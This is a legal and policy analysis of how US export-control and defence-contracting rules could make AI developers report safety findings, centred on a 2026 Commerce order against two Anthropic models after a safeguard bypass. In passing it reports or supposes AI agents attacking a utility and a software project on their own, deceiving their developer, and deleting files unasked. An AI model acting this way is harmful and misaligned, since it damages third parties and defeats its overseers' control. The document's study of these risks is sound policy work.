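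A rule like this would help the US government keep up with what foreign evaluators such as AISI learn about American models. If the developer gave AISI the March report on 10 April, it would have to tell the US government by 10 May, three weeks before the attack on the utility. AISI would not have to wait for permission. But the developer's report to the government would be more useful if it included the finding, because the nuclear rule mainly requires a description of the activity.

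### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended export control to AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the unpublished weights of advanced models. The bureau reasoned that advanced models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the weights were the part most worth controlling because a model's design is often public or easy to copy.

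Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains how the entry worked. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used. Exporting their weights to any country would have required a licence, except when companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners stored the weights securely. The threshold could also rise if someone published an equally capable model that had taken more computing power to train, and the entry would then no longer cover closed models below that level.

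The bureau placed the weights in the control list's "E" group, for technology, so the deemed-export rules applied to them. A developer would have needed a licence to show the weights to some foreign staff in its own offices. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country, which would have covered the French engineer but apparently not a freelance tester from the same town.

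The rule also required reports, mostly about chips. Data centres with a special approval to receive chips had to account for them twice a year and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. The rule did not require anyone to report what a model could do. The conditions for these data centres exempted the intentional publication of weights, data or code, so a developer could have published a model worldwide even if it needed permission to send that model to a single foreign customer.

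The rule formally lasted 22 months but never operated as planned. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. A developer that sent covered weights abroad in that period could therefore have broken the law, even though officials had publicly said they would not enforce the rule.

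Repealing the rule took several attempts. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records that the bureau sent a rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew that rule on 13 March. The bureau removed most of the framework, including the control list's specific entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau can still impose a licence requirement on an individual company by letter.

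### Transfers are not dangers

The US government has made the most serious attempt to govern AI models through export control. Researchers looking to other industries for a reporting system have tended to choose accident reports instead. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, for instance, compares AI with civil nuclear power but draws on the rules for domestic incidents rather than the reports on nuclear assistance to other countries.

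That choice makes sense because export law regulates where an item goes and whether the sender has permission. A developer that discovered the March ability and told no foreigner would have nothing to report under any of the four devices. The June attack might not lead to a report either. The agent sent commands to an American utility, which is not an export. Even if the utility had been in Ontario, the commands would probably not have contained listed technology.

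A duty that applies only when a developer shares a finding, for example with AISI, also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer keeping the finding private. This deterrent is small when the developer only has to file a short form 30 days later, as in the nuclear rules. It is much larger when the developer needs a licence before sharing, as security researchers argued in 2015.

Export law has solved some problems that AI laws have not. It defines when a person "has reason to know", lets companies send a quick notice and investigate afterwards, and penalises them more heavily if they hide what they found. Part 734 also excludes from the controls certain technology that companies release in order to write a published technical standard, so engineers can work on it with foreign rivals, including some on American blacklists.

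A similar exclusion for safety findings could follow the model of vulnerability disclosure. It could let a developer describe a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard to a foreign evaluator, regulator or affected company that needs the information to reduce the risk. Officials would have to decide how far to trust the recipients, since a full account of an attack is as useful to a hostile intelligence service as to a water utility. They could limit the exclusion to named institutions and require a notice after each exchange so that the US government also learned of the finding.

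## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide in response. The controls followed a safety finding that no AI law had required anyone to report. They lasted 18 days and ended with Anthropic promising to report some findings in future.

### From release to shutdown

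On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

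Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By Friday 12 June, about a day later, Anthropic faced an ultimatum. Fortune (2026) describes frantic calls in which Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other available models could do the same things. Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

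A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company. Commerce did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick demanded that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export of either model, including a deemed export (News Times 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). The requirement covered foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

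The letter did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the discussions, reports that less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, found the same vulnerabilities when the company tested them. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

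On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic could give the model to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick quoted from it in a public post and confirmed that deemed exports no longer needed a licence either. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reproduces the post. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

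It is unclear why Commerce changed its mind. The new filter is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic reports that the department's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the government's technical experts ended up closer to Anthropic's view of the risk than to the view behind the order.

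### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the Bureau of Industry and Security notify a company that it needs a licence for an item because there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before.

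The letter's form was ordinary. Section 4817 mentions individual notices as one kind of interim control, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The Anthropic letter was much broader, since it covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce could justify that breadth by arguing that a user in Paris can pass the model's output to someone in Beijing, but an American in Ohio can do the same, and the letter did not restrict Americans.

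The most serious objection concerns remote access, since the model never leaves its servers. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June and that companies had widely relied on them.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise the bureau to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The bureau can also change its own advice, though a court would probably ask why it did so without announcing the change.

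It was equally unclear what Commerce thought it was controlling. The AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights, but the June letter applied to the models themselves. To count as technology, the models would have to be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify one.

Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that they understood section 4817 to require. They also asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether anyone had asked the company to fix it voluntarily, and whether Commerce had tested rival models by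 the same standard.

### The Legion lawsuit

Only one company is known to have taken the dispute to court. Legion LegalTech, an American firm with staff in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington to have the order cancelled. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) lists claims under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions.

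Legion might have struggled to win even with a good argument about remote access. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of what Commerce does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that law's provisions on judicial review. So Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted unconstitutionally or entirely outside its powers.

No court decided the question. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had a stronger interest in a ruling than any of its customers, but it chose to negotiate.

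### The government's defence

In the administration's first public defence of the order, on 14 June, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the reported weakness, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). On this view, the order was a response more to the company's failure to take a warning seriously than to the bypass itself.

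Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a different justification to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI. He also argued that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

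This defence has some merit. Mythos 5 was, by Anthropic's account, better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, so it was reasonable to worry about foreign intelligence services. An emergency power is also of little use if officials must consult for weeks before using it. However, Kessler did not explain why a weakness that other models shared justified restricting only Anthropic's, and the government has not published its evaluation.

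Kessler also presented the episode as a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models. When asked whether the administration would publish industry-wide rules, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

### Foreign staff and outside testers

For people who do safety work, the order was much stricter than the ordinary deemed-export rules. For example, the French engineer in San Francisco apparently could not have relied on the exception for cybersecurity items, because the June letter required an individual licence, though a colleague with permanent residency could have continued working.

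The engineer could not legally have used Fable 5 to reproduce Amazon's finding or to check whether the new filter worked. The letter of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version that needed repair.

The exemption in the second letter covered employees and did not mention contractors, so a freelance tester from abroad seems to have needed a licence until 30 June. A foreign government institute seems to have needed one too, unless it was in the annex, and Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations. AISI tested Mythos 5 in July, after the controls had ended, and caught the model attacking a real software project. If the controls had lasted another month, Anthropic would have needed a licence before AISI could run that test.

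Indirect access is harder to control. National Law Review (2026) warns that a company can make a deemed export when its internal tools or automated agents pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Many safety teams run their tests through shared tools like these, so removing someone's login would not be enough. The company would need to know which tools call which model and who can use each tool.

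The order did not clearly stop staff from discussing what they had already found. A sentence such as "the filter failed in three tests" does not give anyone access to a model, and it probably does not count as technology either. But an engineer with 90 minutes' notice and a threat of prosecution might well stop sharing anything until a lawyer had reviewed it. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer (2026). With that information, it could perhaps respond to another letter by cutting off only foreign users.

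### A finding from another company

Amazon apparently had no legal duty to report what it found. California and New York place that duty on the model's developer, and neither state counts a bypassed safeguard as an incident. Amazon was in a similar position to the outside evaluator in the water utility example, who got past the model's safeguards in April. Amazon's finding still led to an order against Anthropic in about a day, well within the 72 hours New York will allow for a first report.

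Officials had little time to check the claim. When Anthropic published its statement on 12 June, it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and Rasser notes that it is unclear whether any third party had validated the claim. Amazon was not a neutral source, because it has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude but also builds its own models. Rasser's concern is that, even if Amazon acted in good faith, officials with no standard way to test such claims end up taking one technology company's word over another's. He argues for a statutory agency to do the testing.

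Even a short delay might have helped. CAISI could have tried the same technique on other models over a weekend, and Anthropic could have answered in writing. In November, experts reviewed Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography for two weeks and found that it did not require emergency measures, although it had sounded far more alarming.

The order also gave developers a reason not to report jailbreaks they found in their own models. Anthropic believes no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that applying the order's standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. After June, a developer that found a bypass in its own model had to consider that reporting it to the government might get the model taken off the market. Fixing the bypass without telling anyone would have looked safer, at least until an outsider found it too.

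### Whether Anthropic's promise is enforceable

The withdrawal letter of 30 June records three commitments by Anthropic. Spencer Fane lists them as proactively detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and informing the government of malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

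Anthropic's public version is somewhat more specific. In it, Anthropic promises to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response. It also promises the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. The table compares the promise to notify with the duty under California law.

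| | Anthropic's promise | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anthropic | Every frontier developer |
| Trigger | Malicious activity, significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | A critical safety incident, which in most cases means that someone has died or been hurt |
| Deadline | None published | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Recipient | "Appropriate government counterparts" | Cal OES |
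| Consequence of a breach | Commerce may require a licence again | A fine of up to $1 million, for large developers only |

The promise covers some findings earlier than the statute does. It would cover the April jailbreak in the water utility example, and probably a theft of model weights before anyone was hurt. It fits the June attack badly, because "malicious activity" suggests a person with bad intentions, and the agent in that attack acted on its own. In most of the real incidents that Anthropic disclosed later in 2026, an agent also acted on its own.

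The promise is weak as a legal obligation. It is not a statute or a regulation, and nothing public suggests that it is a contract a court could order Anthropic to perform. A false report to the bureau might break export law, but failing to report probably would not. Commerce's main way to enforce the promise is to bring back the licence requirement. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion and so is not neutral, complains that the letter sets no criteria for doing this and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

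That sanction is also badly suited to policing reports, because Commerce is unlikely to shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users over a notice that came a week late. But for a serious breach, the threat is a far stronger deterrent than California's fine. The sanction also depends on the legal theory that remote access is an export, which Legion challenged. If a court rejected that theory, Commerce could no longer use the sanction to enforce the promise.

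The only public assessment of Anthropic's compliance came from Lutnick, who said on 2 September that the company had "done what we asked" and that the administration trusted it (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). Outsiders cannot check this because the detailed terms are still secret. A general reporting duty would at least let other developers and the public see what the government expects developers to report.

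### Export controls as a threat to other developers

Officials soon described the episode as a warning to the rest of the industry. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

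Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of how developers report incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, was more direct in October. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) summarises his interview with The Information, in which he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to deal with uncooperative companies. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of technology, and added that the executive branch had other tools, such as Justice Department enforcement.

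Michael also claimed that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic says it disputed how serious the finding was. Both accounts may describe the same phone calls. Michael is not a neutral witness, since he had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

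His statement did not create a duty to report, and section 744.22 concerns the risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item, not a company's failure to answer questions. Commerce would need to find such a risk before it sent another letter. That might not be difficult if the model were highly capable, and the bureau does not have to publish its reasons. A developer deciding whether to report a borderline finding would probably take the threat seriously, even if its lawyers thought the legal argument was weak.

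The bureau's November rule on remote access to advanced chips did not specify when access to a model needs a licence. The industry-wide standards Kessler expected do not appear to have been published by early December, so developers still have no official list of the findings that could lead to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

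## Defence contracting as a model: 72-hour reports and duties on subcontractors

Companies that handle sensitive information for the US military must report cyberattacks on that information to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Their contracts require this, and also require them to put the same duty on their subcontractors, including foreign ones that no American regulator supervises.

The main contract term is clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the Pentagon's own rules to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that all agencies follow. In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting both to remove provisions that are neither required by statute nor essential to sound purchasing. The clause's current text is in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued by the Department of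 War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. A class deviation tells contracting officers to use new wording before the formal rules change.

The Defense Department's rewrite of its cybersecurity clauses did not change the reporting duty. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* lists clause 7012 as unchanged, and the clause's current reporting paragraphs match those in the earlier text, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024).

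### From discovery to forensic access

The clause protects "covered defense information". This is unclassified material, such as technical drawings of a weapon, that the contractor receives or creates for the contract and must safeguard under law or government policy.

A "cyber incident" is an action taken through computer networks that compromises a system or the information in it, or has "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on either. The word "potentially" seems to cover some near misses. The definition doesn't require a hostile outsider, so an AI agent that broke into its own developer's network could cause a cyber incident. But the contractor must report an incident only if it affects covered defense information, a system that handles such information, or support that the contract designates as critical to military operations.

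When a contractor discovers such an incident, it must:

- search for evidence of which computers, accounts and data were compromised, including on its other networks;
- report to the Pentagon through an online portal, DIBNet, within 72 hours of discovery;
- send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center;
- keep images of the affected systems, and the relevant network records, for at least 90 days after it reports;
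- give the Pentagon access, on request, to any further information or equipment needed for a forensic analysis.

The portal accepts reports only from companies with an approved digital certificate. A company that first applies for one after a break-in could lose much of its 72 hours.

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows how early the 72-hour reporting period can start. On 5 July, its staff found that an internal server had been compromised. Nothing public suggests that the server held covered defense information, but if it had, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face.

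The clause also gives the government much more information than California and New York get from their short reports. The Pentagon can examine the evidence itself, so it doesn't have to accept the contractor's explanation of what went wrong.

In return, the government must protect trade secrets and anything that identifies the contractor against unauthorised release. The Pentagon can still share what it learns with organisations whose missions may be affected, those helping to fix the problem, and counterintelligence and law enforcement agencies. It can also share this information for national security purposes, and use the incident report itself for any other lawful government purpose. If it hires another company to analyse the evidence, that company may use the information only for this work, and the contractor that reported the incident can sue it for a breach.

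Under the accompanying policy, a report is not by itself evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. The contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the contractor complied. Officials can still use the report as part of a wider assessment, so the policy is not a safe harbour, but it gives a company some reason to report an attack that it had taken proper steps to prevent.

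### One incident at a foreign subcontractor

Suppose an American AI developer has a Pentagon contract to adapt an agent that protects the water systems of military bases. The developer hires a security firm in Poland to test the agent and sends it maps of the pump networks, under an export licence if one is needed. The Polish firm hires a Lithuanian engineering company to build a simulation from the maps. At 9 a.m. on 1 June, the Lithuanian company discovers that an intruder has copied the maps.

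The maps are covered defense information, so the developer had to include the 7012 clause in its contract with the Polish firm, changing only the names of the parties. The Polish firm had to do the same in its contract with the Lithuanian company. This requirement, known as a flow-down clause, produces the following sequence.

| When | Who acts | What the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| By 9 a.m. on 4 June | The Lithuanian company | Report directly to the Pentagon |
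| As soon as practicable after that | The Lithuanian company, then the Polish firm | Pass the report's official number up the chain until it reaches the developer |
| Until at least 1 September, if the report went in on 3 June | The Lithuanian company | Preserve the evidence |
| Whenever the Pentagon asks | The Lithuanian company | Give access for forensic analysis |

Direct reporting by subcontractors is probably the best feature of the system. In this example, the Pentagon should know about the incident by 4 June even if the Polish firm takes a week to pass on the news, and neither company above the Lithuanian one can soften its account. California's and New York's AI laws require only the developer to report.

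However, the developer may learn very little, because the clause entitles it only to the report's number. The developer would need a separate term in its contracts to find out which maps the intruder took.

European data protection law might also restrict what the Lithuanian company can hand over if its disk images contain employees' private messages. The clause requires contractors to obey applicable laws on electronic communications and data, but it has no procedure for a conflict between those laws and a request for access. The Pentagon also has no contract with the Lithuanian company, so in practice it would have to enforce the clause by putting pressure on the developer, which could replace the Polish firm or insist that it find another supplier.

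### Suspicious contacts and foreign owners

A company that works with classified information needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that it can be trusted with it. Cleared companies have further reporting duties under section 117.8 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Pentagon's rewrite of its procurement rules expressly keeps the industrial security programme's requirements.

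One of these duties covers suspicious contacts. An older official definition, in DSS's *Reporting Suspicious Contacts*, includes attempts by people of any nationality to get unauthorised access to classified information, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting an employee. DSS's successor, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021), gives more everyday examples, such as a business contact who asks for information outside the scope of a contract, or who wants to know about an employee's colleagues or duties. Cleared staff must also report certain foreign travel and foreign contacts of their own, under a rule in the Federal Register (2020).

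The company has to report a suspicion even if it has no proof and no harm has occurred. In AI, a similar duty could alert the government to an attempted theft of model weights before it succeeded. It could also hinder ordinary safety work. A foreign evaluator who notices something odd in a model will naturally ask for more than the contract promised, which is close to one of DCSA's examples. A cautious security officer might report the evaluator, and engineers might then stop answering such questions.

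Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, also require cleared companies to report "changed conditions" that affect their eligibility for classified information, including material changes in foreign ownership, control or influence. A company must also report negotiations that may reasonably lead to foreign control, so the government can learn of a deal before anyone signs it. A cleared AI developer negotiating to sell a controlling stake to a foreign fund would have to report the talks.

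The Pentagon wants to extend disclosure of foreign ownership to unclassified work. A rule it proposed on 7 May 2026 would require contractors and subcontractors with awards above $5 million to disclose their beneficial owners and any foreign control or influence before an award, a modification or the exercise of an option, according to Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026). Inside Government Contracts' *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) puts the number of affected companies at nearly 40,000. Commercial products and services, which include most of what AI developers sell, would generally be exempt. A senior official could remove the exemption if a contract posed a potential risk to national security, but the proposal gives little guidance on how to decide.

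### When a foreign government has seen the code

Section 1655 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 is the closest thing in American procurement law to a duty to report what a company has shared with a foreign government. It bars the Pentagon from using certain technology, including information technology and weapon systems, unless the supplier discloses who has seen the code. The Pentagon's draft rule, published in the Federal Register as *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), describes three disclosures:

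- whether the supplier has let any foreign government review the code of a non-commercial product developed for the Pentagon, or has agreed to;
- whether it has let a government on a special list of countries review the source code of any product the Pentagon uses or intends to use, or has agreed to;
- whether it has held or sought an export licence for information technology containing code custom-developed for a non-commercial product that the Pentagon uses or intends to use.

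The first two go back to August 2013. Open-source software is exempt, but ordinary commercial products are not. Suppliers would have to keep their answers up to date and make their subcontractors disclose too. If the secretary of defense finds a risk to national security, the secretary must take appropriate measures to reduce it and can attach conditions to the purchase.

Suppose a developer builds a version of its agent for the Pentagon and lets Britain's AISI read the code that connects the agent to its tools. The developer would have to make the first disclosure, even though Britain is a close ally. If AISI only sent requests to the model and read the answers, the developer would probably have nothing to disclose, because AISI would not have reviewed any code. It is doubtful whether model weights count as code, since they are numbers that a program uses, not instructions that a person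 can read.

The draft goes further than Congress did. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) notes that the draft's operative text covers disclosure to "a foreign person or foreign government" and does not limit the second question to the listed countries. On that wording, a developer might have to disclose that a French engineer in its own San Francisco office had read the code. Steptoe's *DoD Proposes New Rules Requiring Disclosure of Foreign Access to Software Code* adds that the duty would apply even to code under the lightest export controls, and that many companies may not have the records they would need. Those records would have to show which foreigners had read the code since 2013.

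Comments on the draft closed in January 2025, and the Pentagon does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, more than eight years after Congress passed the act. The rewrite may have added to the delay. In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026), officials describe working through a backlog of rules from defence acts while "changing everything" else. Until there is a final rule, contracting officers have no standard clause for collecting the disclosures.

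### Dangerous defects in parts

The government and its suppliers also share warnings about bad parts through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) database. Under FAR 52.246-26, a 2019 clause, a contractor must report a counterfeit part, or a serious defect in a part with more than one use, within 60 days of becoming aware of the problem or having reason to suspect it. The most serious category, a critical nonconformance, includes defects likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product. Contractors must also check the database so that they can avoid installing parts other companies have reported.

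The 2019 clause exempts foreign companies that have no office, place of business or paying agent in the United States. They do not have to check the database and must not submit reports to it. If an exempt Polish firm found a dangerous valve, it would tell its customer, and the warning would reach the database only if an American company higher up the supply chain reported it. The exemption keeps sensitive information about military parts away from foreign firms, but it prevents some of the people most likely to find defects from reporting them directly.

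A database like this would suit the April finding in the water utility example, in which a few reworded requests got past the model's safeguards. Rival models often share such weaknesses, much as different aircraft use the same bolt. A 60-day deadline would be far too long, because an attacker can use a jailbreak the day after someone discovers it. Access to the database would also need tight control, because a jailbreak report, unlike a warning about a bad valve, can help attackers. The current clause would rarely apply to AI companies, because contracting officers do not use it when they buy commercial products and services.

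### What AI developers who sell to the government must report

An AI developer with a Pentagon contract must file 72-hour reports if it handles covered defense information, unless the contract is solely for off-the-shelf items. A developer can also come under the rules without selling anything to the Pentagon. If a defence contractor uses an outside cloud service to store or process covered information, it must make sure that the provider follows the rules on reports, evidence and access. A shipbuilder that put covered technical drawings through a hosted AI model would need to make sure that the model's host follows those rules.

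These duties protect the Pentagon's information and do not cover what a developer learns about its model. In the water utility example, the developer would have had nothing to report in March or April, because the break-in on the practice system and the evaluator's jailbreak were both authorised tests. The June attack probably would not have been reportable either, because a town's utility is not normally a defence contractor. A theft of model weights would be reportable if the weights were stored on a system with covered defense information, or if the developer had adapted the model for the military and the weights themselves needed protection. The theft of an ordinary commercial model's weights from a separate network would not be reportable.

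Civilian agencies may soon impose a similar deadline. A rule proposed on 23 June 2026 would require their contractors to report incidents involving controlled unclassified information, a broad category that includes personal records and law enforcement files. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that these reports would be due to CISA within 72 hours of discovery. The first version, in January 2025, allowed only eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Officials lengthened the period partly to get more accurate first reports. The June proposals also set a 72-hour reporting deadline for several bans on foreign technology, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, so that deadline is becoming standard in federal contracts.

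The civilian proposal fits AI agents well because it counts the improper modification or destruction of protected information as an incident, even without an intruder. If an agent working for a benefits agency deleted a thousand case files without being told to, the agent's supplier would have 72 hours to report it. The proposal also addresses the problem the Lithuanian company faced. A contractor that cannot comply because of a foreign law would have to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion, and the two could then agree on other safeguards. Cloud providers approved under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, would not have to file a separate report if they followed FedRAMP's procedures.

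Contract terms written specifically for AI have focused on matters other than reporting. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates standing contracts for other agencies to use, proposed an AI clause that dealt mainly with the government's rights over its data and its freedom to use a model for any lawful purpose. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for its AI suppliers, covering risks such as tampering and model theft. Better security should reduce the number of incidents, but the government would not learn from it what a model can do.

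Defence contracts can also prevent a developer from reporting. Under DFARS 252.204-7000, a contractor may not release unclassified information about its contract to anyone outside the company without written approval, unless the information is already public or comes from research agreed to be fundamental. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release, and subcontractors must submit their requests through the contractor.

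Suppose a version of the agent built for the Pentagon deceived its developer in a way that California and New York both count as a critical safety incident. The ten business days for Pentagon approval usually span two weeks, which leaves about a day before California's 15-day deadline, but New York's 72 hours would run out long before then. Since only California's law has an exception for conflicting federal contracts, the developer would have to ask the Pentagon for a very quick answer to meet New York's deadline. It would need the same approval before describing the episode to AISI.

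### How well contractors comply

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the security requirements that accompany the 72-hour duty, such as using multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company with weak security is less likely to notice an intruder, and so less likely to report one.

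A contractor's fast report is of limited use if it stays in the office that received it, and the Pentagon has not always handled incident information well. GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon's records of cyber incidents were often incomplete and that the department could not always show that the right leaders had been told.

To solve the first problem, the Pentagon planned to require many contractors to pass a third-party assessment from 10 November 2026, under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme. On 13 July it suspended that phase of the programme and began a 60-day review. Mayer Brown reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer justified the suspension by saying that high costs and a severe shortage of assessors were driving small and innovative companies away from defence work. Contractors still have to assess themselves, and the government can still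 inspect some of them.

The threat of litigation partly replaces the checks that assessors would have made. A company that falsely certifies its security can be liable under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its losses. Mayer Brown describes false certifications as a frequent basis for investigations and settlements. The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which gives an engineer who knows a certification is false a strong incentive to come forward. California's AI law protects some employees who report but offers them no financial reward.

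Writing the duty into contracts seems to have been easier than checking that companies comply. The Pentagon has required these security controls for nearly a decade and still mostly relies on companies' own assessments. Checking compliance would probably be harder for AI, because far fewer people are qualified to judge whether a developer monitors its agents properly than to check for multifactor authentication. We can't tell from this evidence how many incidents contractors discover and conceal.

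### What an AI clause could borrow

The most useful features to copy are the short deadline combined with a duty to preserve evidence, and the requirement that subcontractors report directly to the government. A duty to keep records for 90 days after a report does not help if logs were deleted before anyone found the incident, so an AI version should also require developers to keep records of their test runs from the start. Direct reporting would let a contractor that ran dangerous tests for a developer report without waiting for the developer's lawyers. The subcontractor duty would not cover AISI and similar government institutes, because they are not the developer's subcontractors.

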